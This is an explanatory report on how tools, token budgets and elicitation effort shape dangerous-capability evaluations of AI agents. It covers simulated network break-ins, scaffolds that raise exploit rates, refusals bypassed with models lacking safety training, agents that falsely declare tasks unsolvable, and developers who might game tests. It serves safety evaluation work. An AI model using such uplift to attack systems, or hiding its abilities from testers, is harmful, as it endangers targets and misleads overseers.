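The cleanest comparison is between the finished model with its tools switched off and with them on. The table also includes GPT-3, which had no tools and about 25 times as many weights as this model.

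| Test | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (ASDiv) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Maths problems (MAWPS) | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

A calculator nearly tripled Toolformer's maths scores and put this small model well ahead of the much larger GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues estimate that matching its gains on maths, facts and dates without tools would have taken more than 20 times the original training computation, while the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of that original amount. GPT-3 stayed far ahead on general knowledge, which Schick and colleagues attribute to Toolformer's simple search engine and its inability to reword a failed search. Toolformer was also much more limited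 than a modern agent, because it could make only one tool call per question and couldn't pass one tool's result to another.

The researchers also trained four smaller models, with between 124 million and 1.6 billion weights, to use three of the tools. The two smallest did about equally well with and without them, except that Wikipedia search, which was easier to use, helped somewhat. Tools began to make a clear difference at 775 million weights and still made a large difference in the biggest model. Five sizes are too few to show how sharp the change was, but step-by-step prompting also helped only above a certain scale.

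How much skill a model needs to benefit from a tool depends on the tool. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a basic computer with a command line, a file editor and internet access, without retraining them. They compared each model's scores with and without the computer in six areas. The six stronger models improved in 32 of 36 comparisons. GPT-5 rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics, though it lost almost seven points in biomedicine. The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics. On average, it took nearly twice as many turns as the others but seldom used them to calculate anything or open a file.

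Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B further on general reading tasks, with the documents stored as files on the computer. Its mathematics score with the computer rose to 53.3%, slightly above its new score of 51.0% without one. A test before this training would have suggested that access to a computer made the model less capable, but a modest amount of fine-tuning reversed the effect.

An incomplete set of tools can be equally misleading. In *TopoBench* (2026), accuracy on 50 hard logic puzzles fell from 40% without tools to 26% with tools for making moves and drawing the board, because the longer exchanges led to repeated backtracking. Adding a tool that summarised the state of the puzzle in numbers raised accuracy to 42%, though this is a gain of only eight puzzles and some of it may be due to chance. Three further tools together added only four more puzzles.

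Giving an agent more tools can also make it perform worse. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), offering an agent all 158 tools, instead of a relevant selection, cut its accuracy from 24.9% to 18.0% on tasks where tools should help. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) found that most models wrote worse hardware designs with tools than without. The agents had to submit their work by editing files through a command line, which gave them extra ways to fail.

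### How well the premises hold

The assumption that every step must succeed fits an attack across a large network much better than it fits email fraud. It can also be too strict for long projects, since people who fail at one step often find another way. If each step has a 90% chance of success and an independent fallback, the project succeeds 74% of the time even without a checking tool, so adding one helps much less.

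There is better evidence that a few weak steps can hold a model back. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the test gave little evidence of how well it could have attacked the equipment itself. In biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes agents that could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but failed to design a complete plasmid (a small ring of DNA), for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

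Singer and colleagues tested this more directly in three of their networks, using the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. When the model carried out every kind of action itself, it failed in all three. When it carried out only one kind and the specialised programs did the rest, it could succeed in all three, depending on which kind it carried out. The model could handle some parts of the job, but the parts it couldn't handle were enough to make the whole attempt fail.

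Some tools are easier to add than others. A user can write or download software that acts on a model's output without involving the developer. Sometimes the model chooses the tool itself. In one of Cheng and colleagues' chemistry tasks, the model had only the names of some compounds, so it installed a program that turns chemical names into structures, along with the software needed to run it, and continued the task. But building something like Incalmo takes specialist knowledge, although copying it takes much less, and laboratory robots are expensive however good the model is.

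### Small average gains

Averaged over many tasks, tools usually bring modest gains. METR's improvements to an agent in 2024 added eight percentage points. In *AgentVista* (2026), a benchmark of hard tasks involving images, a full set of tools raised Gemini 3 Pro from 18.18% to 27.27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.40% to 17.70%. If these gains are typical, abrupt jumps should be rare.

But the same average gain could come from a slight improvement on every task or a complete change on a few. If a tool made nine tasks in every hundred go from impossible to certain and did nothing for the others, the average would rise by nine points, about as much as Gemini's did. Safety depends on whether any of those nine tasks is dangerous. The two models also gained from different tools. Search alone gave Gemini almost its whole gain, raising its score to 26.32%, but did nothing for Claude, which gained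 almost entirely from image processing.

Attack simulations also show that average progress can be gradual shortly before the first complete success. The AI Security Institute tested successive models on its 32-step attack with a budget of 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No model finished the attack in that period. Two months later, with ten times the token budget, Mythos Preview became the first to finish it. Better models and more tokens caused that change, rather than new tools.

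Some tools add very little, usually because the model can already do what the tool does. Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 problems in AutoformBench with the relevant textbook and 200 without it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that banning an image-zooming tool during both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.1%. Agents that were allowed the tool had largely stopped using it by the end of training.

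### Models that testers already equip with tools

A more serious objection is that testers now examine models with tools. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, agents attempting the 32-step attack had a standard set of security-testing programs and some more specialised ones. The AI Security Institute's biology agents could search the web and run specialist software. Developers also train their models to use tools, so users can unlock less additional ability than they could in 2023.

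Some evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed. On a set of software tasks, the AI Security Institute found that the best scaffolds written by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, but the advantage then began to shrink. The institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy. In 2026, Arnal and colleagues found that Opus 5 solved 211 of the 341 problems with their own simple scaffold and 218 with the much more polished Claude Code.

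For ordinary software, this objection is largely right. A test that gives a strong model a command line and internet access already covers thousands of programs, since the model can install whatever it needs. But the model that succeeded in three of Singer and colleagues' 40 networks also had a command line. It didn't write anything like the specialised programs with which it succeeded in 37, though in principle it could have.

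Testers also can't connect a model to tools that don't exist yet or that they can't obtain, such as next year's design software, a private database or a company's unreleased model. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in particular about the use of other models as tools, and Toolformer was already calling another model in 2023. The size of the untested gap at any moment is therefore uncertain.

### Physical work, defenders and scarce materials

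Tools may also make little difference if the hardest part of a project can't be done on a computer. Suppose that 29 of a project's 30 steps each succeed 90% of the time, but the remaining step, obtaining a controlled material, succeeds only 5% of the time. The whole project succeeds in about 0.2% of attempts. A checking tool that raises the other steps to 99% raises the project's success rate to just under 4%. This sixteenfold increase could matter if many people are trying, but the rate can't exceed 5% until somebody finds a more reliable way to get the material. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, who had to do the physical work themselves, faced a milder version of this limit.

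Defenders especially limit an attacker's ability to correct errors, because an attacker who fails may not get a second try. If half of all failed steps raise an alarm that ends the attack, the success rate in the 30-step example is 18% rather than 74%, even if the attacker notices every failure. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested leading systems on simulated networks, some with defences, concluded that the systems were still far from reliable attackers. The systems struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in, and they left warning signs when defences were active. Most of the large effects of tools were measured in tests where mistakes had no consequences, so they probably overstate the jump an attacker would get against a well-defended target.

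These limits can change, however. Defences vary, and an attacker can look for a target that has few. With connected equipment, a model can request physical work. In 2023, the system that linked GPT-4 to laboratory robots made several chemicals this way. Few people have such equipment, so most can't easily give a model laboratory tools. But an organisation that already owns an automated laboratory may need only some software to connect a model to it.

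## How much computation the test allows

An agent with every tool it needs can still fail a test because it runs out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the 32-step attack on a simulated company network until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Testers who set too low a limit on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, can mistake an unfinished attempt for a lack of ability.

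### Why agents gain from more tokens

Extra tokens soon stop helping a model that answers a question from memory, but an agent can use them to explore a system, check whether a step worked, and try something else if it didn't.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks. The table gives the share of tasks the model solved.

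| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reason at length, then answer | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Write several separate solutions and keep the best | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Write a solution, get feedback and revise it | 57.8% | 93.3% |

With 20,000 tokens, revising after feedback solved about 98% of the tasks, while the other two methods levelled off well below 100%. With 1,000 tokens, revising had looked like the worst method because the model had hardly any room to revise. There were only fifteen tasks, and the small dip in the second row is due to chance, but the reversal in the third row is much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

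According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, earlier agents gained little from a large token budget because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. But AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than hacking tests usually allow. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

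Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI looked up the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It estimates that a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. But the relationship is loose. AISI's own rough examples range from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to billions for a week's, a much steeper rise than it estimated.

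### Seven tests with larger budgets

The most detailed study of budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published in June 2026. They tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 on five sets of tasks:

- **TerminalBench:** 86 jobs on a command line.
- **SWE-Bench Pro:** 100 changes to real software projects.
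- **FrontierMath:** 12 expert-level maths problems.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** 100 questions, none of them multiple-choice, so that an agent couldn't try each option in turn.
- **HealthBench:** 100 medical conversations, graded against criteria that doctors wrote.

The models had a command line and a code interpreter for the first three sets and no tools for the other two. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier results on 71 short hacking tasks and the 32-step attack, which brought the total to 12 models and seven tests.

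They made three changes to the usual set-up. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million in the hacking tests. When the model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, it replaced the older part with a summary so it could continue past the limit on how much it can read at once. In the five main tests, it could submit up to 999 answers, though another model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

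In those tests, each model tried every task ten times. In five attempts, the feedback showed only that the software had saved the model's answer. In the other five, it showed whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned.

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens an attempt had used when it first reached its best score. From these records they drew a cumulative success curve:

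*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ · **1**(*k*ᵢ ≤ *t*)

*N* is the number of attempts, *s*ᵢ is the best score in attempt *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it got that score. The term **1**(*k*ᵢ ≤ *t*) equals 1 if *k*ᵢ is no more than *t*, and 0 otherwise. For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, *S*(*t*) is the share of attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task and succeeds in three, after 200,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens. A tester who allowed 1 million tokens per attempt would report a success rate of 20%, and one who allowed 10 million would report 60%.

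The slope at the budget limit *B* shows whether the curve is still rising when the test stops:

*g* = (*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

*g* is the gain from the last doubling of tokens, converted to percentage points per tenfold increase. If success rises from 58% to 60% between 5 and 10 million tokens, *g* is 2/0.301, or about 6.6. McFadyen and colleagues describe the remaining growth as weak if *g* is below 1.

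### Gains beyond the usual budget

The next table compares other testers' typical budgets with the larger ones in the study. The last column gives the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
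| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench scores barely moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. TerminalBench's budget rose by only about a third, so its scores would have risen little even if they depended strongly on the budget. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget was closer to FrontierMath's than to HealthBench's, but this estimate is rough because the budget increase was so small. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

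AISI's later summary reports a much bigger gain for software. Performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, though the summary doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. The two results are compatible because McFadyen and colleagues measured the TerminalBench gain starting from 7.3 million tokens, by which point most of the improvement had happened.

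For most TerminalBench tasks, the gain from 1 million tokens is a better guide to what an ordinary test misses than the gain from 7.3 million. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, and the study estimates that agents use 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, the longest limit for any task. The median limit is only 15 minutes, and the shortest, 10 minutes, corresponds to about 1 million tokens.

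Larger budgets kept improving results on the hacking tasks, even when the budgets were already very large. No model solved about 8% of these tasks until the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. All ten models that tried the short hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit. An attacker needs no special skill to get this benefit. In the AI Security Institute's study of simulated attacks, going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator only had to allow a longer run.

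### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten. If a task needs at least 5 million tokens of work, ten attempts with 1 million each will all fail, while one long attempt might succeed. But if the task needs only 50,000 tokens and the agent gets it right one time in five, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time. In a single long attempt, the agent might keep pursuing the same wrong idea.

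McFadyen and colleagues used attempts they had already recorded to estimate the effect of dividing the budget among several attempts. The table gives average results at each test's full budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. It also gives the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Ten attempts do better from about |
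|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

Splitting the budget into shorter attempts helped most when the model only had to answer a question, and much less when it had to build on its earlier work. Newer models gained less from splitting in all five tests. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

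The HealthBench gain is probably too high, because picking the best of ten attempts favours answers that got a generous grade by luck. A language model graded the answers, and its grades often differed a lot from those of two stronger models. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten attempts. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more trustworthy because its grading was far more accurate.

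### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model might score higher because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three separately on six of the tests, leaving out the 32-step attack because it is a single task. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves at least twice, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few tokens it writes to solve them.

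Reach improved with newer models in all six tests, and reliability improved in all but HealthBench. On short hacking tasks of average difficulty, the newest model's reach was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's, and its reliability was about 22 points higher. Efficiency improved in four tests, but not clearly in FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest to solve a typical hacking task.

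Tests with small token budgets are particularly likely to miss gains in reach. In the hacking, TerminalBench and FrontierMath tests, these gains were concentrated on harder tasks. Two models can look similar with 1 million tokens and very different with 50 million. The averages also hide the tasks on which newer models did worse than their predecessors, which AISI puts at roughly 10% to 30% of the total, depending on the test.

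AISI concludes that newer models turn extra computation into larger gains. But MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest useful budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The results of McFadyen and colleagues partly support both views. Newer models had clearly steeper curves on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, but the other three tests showed little or no such pattern.

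### Time horizons at different budgets

A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, also depends on the token budget. For one recent model, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI earlier estimated, this sixfold rise equals about a year of progress.

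For current frontier models, the estimated horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. The increase is well supported, but the 14-hour figure is much less certain than the two-hour one because it is longer than any of the hacking tasks in AISI's set in May 2026. AISI also said then that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It has since used a different statistical method to produce the estimate for 50 million tokens.

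The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.8 months at the smaller budget, they would double every three months at the larger one. After a year, they would be 16 times as long, compared with 5.7 times at the smaller budget.

A time horizon therefore needs to be reported with its token budget. For example, Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that with 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeed half the time on hacking tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

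### Telling the agent whether it is right

Some of the gains from larger budgets depend on feedback about whether an answer is right, which an agent might not get outside a test. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to submit further answers added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each one was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were closer, 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. In the other three main tests, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

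How much this overstates the agent's ability depends on the task. Giving feedback on every answer is reasonable in tests of hacking and programming, where an agent can usually check its own work. It would exaggerate how much a model helps someone trying to grow a virus, because that person has nobody to tell them when an answer is wrong.

Even the results without feedback are somewhat inflated, because an attempt counts as successful if any of its answers was right, although neither the model nor a user would know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall. In a small trial, having a language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests.

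### Fixed budgets and curves

The most obvious reason to fix a budget is to keep results comparable, which is why AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget also doesn't always change how models compare. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each downloadable model matched the same earlier models with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million.

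Cost is another reason, although many long tests are affordable. AISI's hacking attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which isn't much for a government or a large AI company.

Very long tasks are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a test, developed with METR, in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many other programming tests stop at $1 to $10 per task, which would have ended this attempt almost immediately. But another MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, and few release schedules leave time for many tests that long.

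Testers can save money by repeating attempts only where the result is still uncertain. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that does this, and in trials it avoided between 57% and 97% of planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The software requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since safety testers may be looking for one rare success. AISI tried it on public sets of maths problems, science questions and writing tasks. The savings may be smaller for long agent tasks, because testers usually repeat those only a few times. The software also doesn't shorten individual attempts.

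A third argument for a fixed budget is that many users and attackers have little money. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared models at fixed costs because a company choosing a security agent needs to know what it will get for its money. On 39 hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 76.1% of the time within $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% within $2.10. When the model investigated attacks for a defender, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attackers gain more than defenders from extra computation. That may be right, but the defensive comparison starts at $2.10, where the offensive one ends, so it could have missed gains at lower spending.

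A small budget can still buy a lot of tokens, however. By AISI's calculation, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At list prices, it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as either Claude model. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore poorly approximates what someone with little money could afford.

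In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) says that safety tests usually cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. Brown wants testers to plot scores against computation and project the curve to larger budgets. But projecting from $100 to $10 million would be mostly guesswork, because it means extending the curve by five tenfold increases, and AISI's simulated attacks cover a far smaller range.

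A capability curve, which shows a model's score at every budget up to the largest tested, avoids much of the dispute. Readers can compare two models at 2.5 million tokens, or see what someone could do for $10 and how much a richer attacker would gain. Testers don't need a separate experiment for each budget, because the records of a long attempt show when each success came. If the curve flattens early, as it does on HealthBench, a single score is enough, as METR (2026) points out in a review of ways to measure ability.

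Drawing the curve still means paying for its most expensive point. METR also warns that stopping a long attempt early isn't the same as giving the agent a small budget from the start. An agent that knows its budget is small might plan differently, as a person would with a day rather than a week to finish a project. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says nobody knows how much difference this makes. If it matters, the low end of a curve drawn from long attempts will understate what an agent could do if it knew its budget was small.

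### Real and imposed plateaus

A curve can flatten because the model has reached its limit or because the test has. The slope at the budget limit is the natural first check, but on a small test it can depend on luck. FrontierMath had 12 problems, with five attempts at each under each kind of feedback. One extra success during the last doubling of the budget would raise the curve by 1.7 points, giving a slope of about 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, which can be enough to change whether growth counts as weak.

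The reasons attempts ended are more informative. On TerminalBench without feedback, 34.5% of attempts ran out of tokens, so the budget was clearly restricting the agents. Almost none did on HealthBench, where the models kept giving the same answer, which suggests more tokens wouldn't have helped.

That evidence isn't conclusive, because the software ended an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row, even if the model would have given a different answer on its fifth try. Limits on time or on the number of actions can have the same effect. Epoch AI's current MirrorCode rankings allow 10 billion tokens per attempt but only seven days, so they would have cut off the 19-day attempt however many tokens it had left. To find out whether a plateau is real, testers need to relax these other limits as well, and try a different scaffold or divide the budget among several attempts.

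They also need to look at how high the plateau is. In the 32-step attack, the curves of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview flattened before the budget ran out. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its skills. Mythos Preview was completing most of the steps, so its score had little room to rise, and a flat curve near the top doesn't show how the model would do on a harder attack.

AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still do more when it gets more tokens. Testers would have to repeat that check for new models, since the largest useful budget has tended to grow.

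## What a failed test shows

Suppose testers give an agent good tools and enough tokens that its success rate has stopped rising, and it still fails to break into a simulated network. They have learned only that this model failed with this scaffold, these tools and these prompts. Someone else might find a set-up that works. They would have learned more from a success, because breaking into the network once shows that the agent can do it.

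### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. A model that succeeds at a test can do at least what it has just done. When a model fails, nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers brought out its best performance, and more training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could let it succeed.

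The main example is GPT-4 Turbo. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from the text it reads while working. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks partway through, so these near misses aren't reassuring. Testers also can't test for dangers they haven't thought of. A model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify a biological threat that no expert had considered.

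A failed test, on its own, doesn't seem to be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. But testers usually know more than that the model failed, including what they tried, how hard they tried and how the model went wrong.

### What would make a failure reassuring

A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't need to know everything the model could ever do. It needs to know what people are likely to get out of it before the next test. For that purpose, a failure counts as evidence of safety if two further things are true:

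1. The testers tried at least as hard as any likely user would, and with at least as much skill.
2. Their tools were at least as good as any likely user's.

If a strong team can't get the model to do something dangerous, a weaker team probably can't either. This is the best defence of relying on failed tests, and Barnett and Thiergart accept it in principle for deliberate misuse. But they object that testers don't meet the conditions the argument requires. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that tests were missing important abilities or routes to harm.

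How hard testers need to try depends on whom they are standing in for. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) distinguishes malicious users by their skill at drawing abilities out of a model, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. If a well-funded team can't draw out a dangerous ability, that is good evidence that a lone amateur couldn't either, but much weaker evidence about a state, whose best efforts are secret and may exceed the testers' own. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice must use elicitation methods that match the abilities of potential misusers.

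Developers can give testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Testers lose these advantages if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then fine-tune the model in the same way. A safety argument that relies on the testers' access therefore also relies on the company's computer security.

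Both conditions can also stop being true after release, when one user who finds a better method or builds a better tool can share it with everyone else.

Extra work on an AI system can improve its test results a little or a lot. METR's improvements to an agent in 2024 added only eight percentage points, while Naptime's scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results. Testers who haven't seriously tried to improve a system can't tell whether the gain would be small or large.

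### How testers draw out a model's abilities

In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without testers having to do all of that work. Testers make the obvious improvements, look at the remaining failures, and judge which ones somebody else could easily fix.

Before starting, the testers divide their tasks so that they don't tune the agent on the tasks they will use to score it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large set wouldn't need such a large share for tuning.

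The testers then build the best agent they can. METR asks for at least some fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses its tools and pursues a goal over many steps. The agent needs a command line, a chance to reason before acting, and a way to continue when a task becomes too long for the model to read all at once. If several versions exist, the testers should use the strongest.

Next, testers try different prompts, choose among several answers, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. The AI Security Institute begins with a small pilot study and wants every experiment to have a baseline, so that testers know what each change added. Its researchers also record changes that didn't help, which saves colleagues from repeating them.

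Transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, show why it failed. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, declaring the task unsolvable in about 30% of their messages. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. A success rate doesn't distinguish these failures from a lack of hacking skill.

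METR sorts failures into three groups:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would help with almost any task. Examples are refusals, software crashes, and submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of something it read earlier.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one task that could cause trouble in others. An agent might check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could produce mistakes elsewhere.

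When a model fails a test because of its habits rather than a lack of ability, an attentive person without expert knowledge could usually spot and correct the mistake. Such mistakes also tend to go in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a correctable habit, but one that overestimates as often as it underestimates probably has poor judgement.

On the tuning tasks, the testers fix every spurious failure and make an honest attempt to fix the rest. They can stop after dealing with the five most important causes if fixing those only reveals new ones. On the final tasks, they count real failures as failures but still correct spurious ones, either by repairing the problem and running the task again or by counting the attempt as a success.

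### Sorting 14 failures

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 20 final tasks, all break-ins on simulated office networks. It succeeds in six. The testers read the transcripts of the other 14 and sort them as follows:

| What went wrong | Attempts | Kind of failure | Successes after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 3 | Spurious | 3 |
| A mistyped time limit ended the attempt early | 2 | Spurious | 1 |
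| The agent spent its tokens rechecking every step | 3 | Tradeoff | 2 |
| The browser couldn't display one login page | 2 | Tradeoff | 1 |
| The agent misunderstood how the network checks passwords | 4 | Real | Not run again |

To deal with the refusals, the testers switch to a version of the model without safety training. They correct the time limit and rerun those two tasks. METR would call the browser problem a tradeoff, though it looks like an ordinary bug, because code written for one page doesn't help with others. The testers had already seen the password mistake on the tuning tasks, where neither clearer prompts nor fine-tuning fixed it.

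The agent scores 30% before any fixes, 50% after the testers fix the spurious failures, and 65% if they also fix the tradeoffs, which METR makes optional at this stage. For a dangerous capability, 65% seems the better figure, because an attacker interested in one network won't care whether a fix makes the agent worse at other jobs.

Even 65% isn't an upper bound. Seven tasks are still unsolved, and four of those are password failures that count as real only because the testers found no general fix. An attacker who knows how that network checks passwords could explain it in the prompt, and the agent might then succeed.

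### Checking the testers' work

Sorting failures requires judgement, and a developer that wants a low score could call an easily fixed failure real. METR therefore suggests that an outside reviewer read the transcripts and confirm that the testers explained each failure and tried to fix those they had seen before. A drop in the score after the testers exclude or repeat some attempts suggests that somebody is gaming the test.

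Strange patterns in the results can also reveal poor elicitation. An agent that often fails easy tasks may have a badly designed scaffold. One that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts may be interpreting unclear instructions differently each time. If an agent does much better on the tuning tasks than on the final tasks, the testers may have fitted it too closely to the tuning tasks, and a less specialised version might do better.

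A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model remembers a published solution. METR advises testers to look for direct evidence of this, such as long passages copied from the solution or a high score from an agent that seems confused about the task. An unexpectedly high score isn't enough by itself, since excluding every surprising success would hide the sudden gains the test is meant to detect.

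At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve them. The testers can make this declaration without ruling out that one of 100 untried strategies would produce a large gain within a week. This is reasonable for a team with a deadline, but the users of a popular model will together try far more than 100 strategies.

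METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and hadn't yet used them in a full evaluation. It also hadn't tested whether further work affects its three kinds of failure as expected. The approach still gives readers something to check, unlike a bare success rate.

### Attackers and unusual inputs

To judge what an attacker could deliberately get out of a model, testers can compare their own skill, time and equipment with the attacker's. They also need to know whether an unusual input could trigger dangerous behaviour by accident. An agent might read a strange web page, or work for weeks in a situation that no test resembled. Even a team stronger than any attacker could miss such a trigger, because it may be something that neither side would think of.

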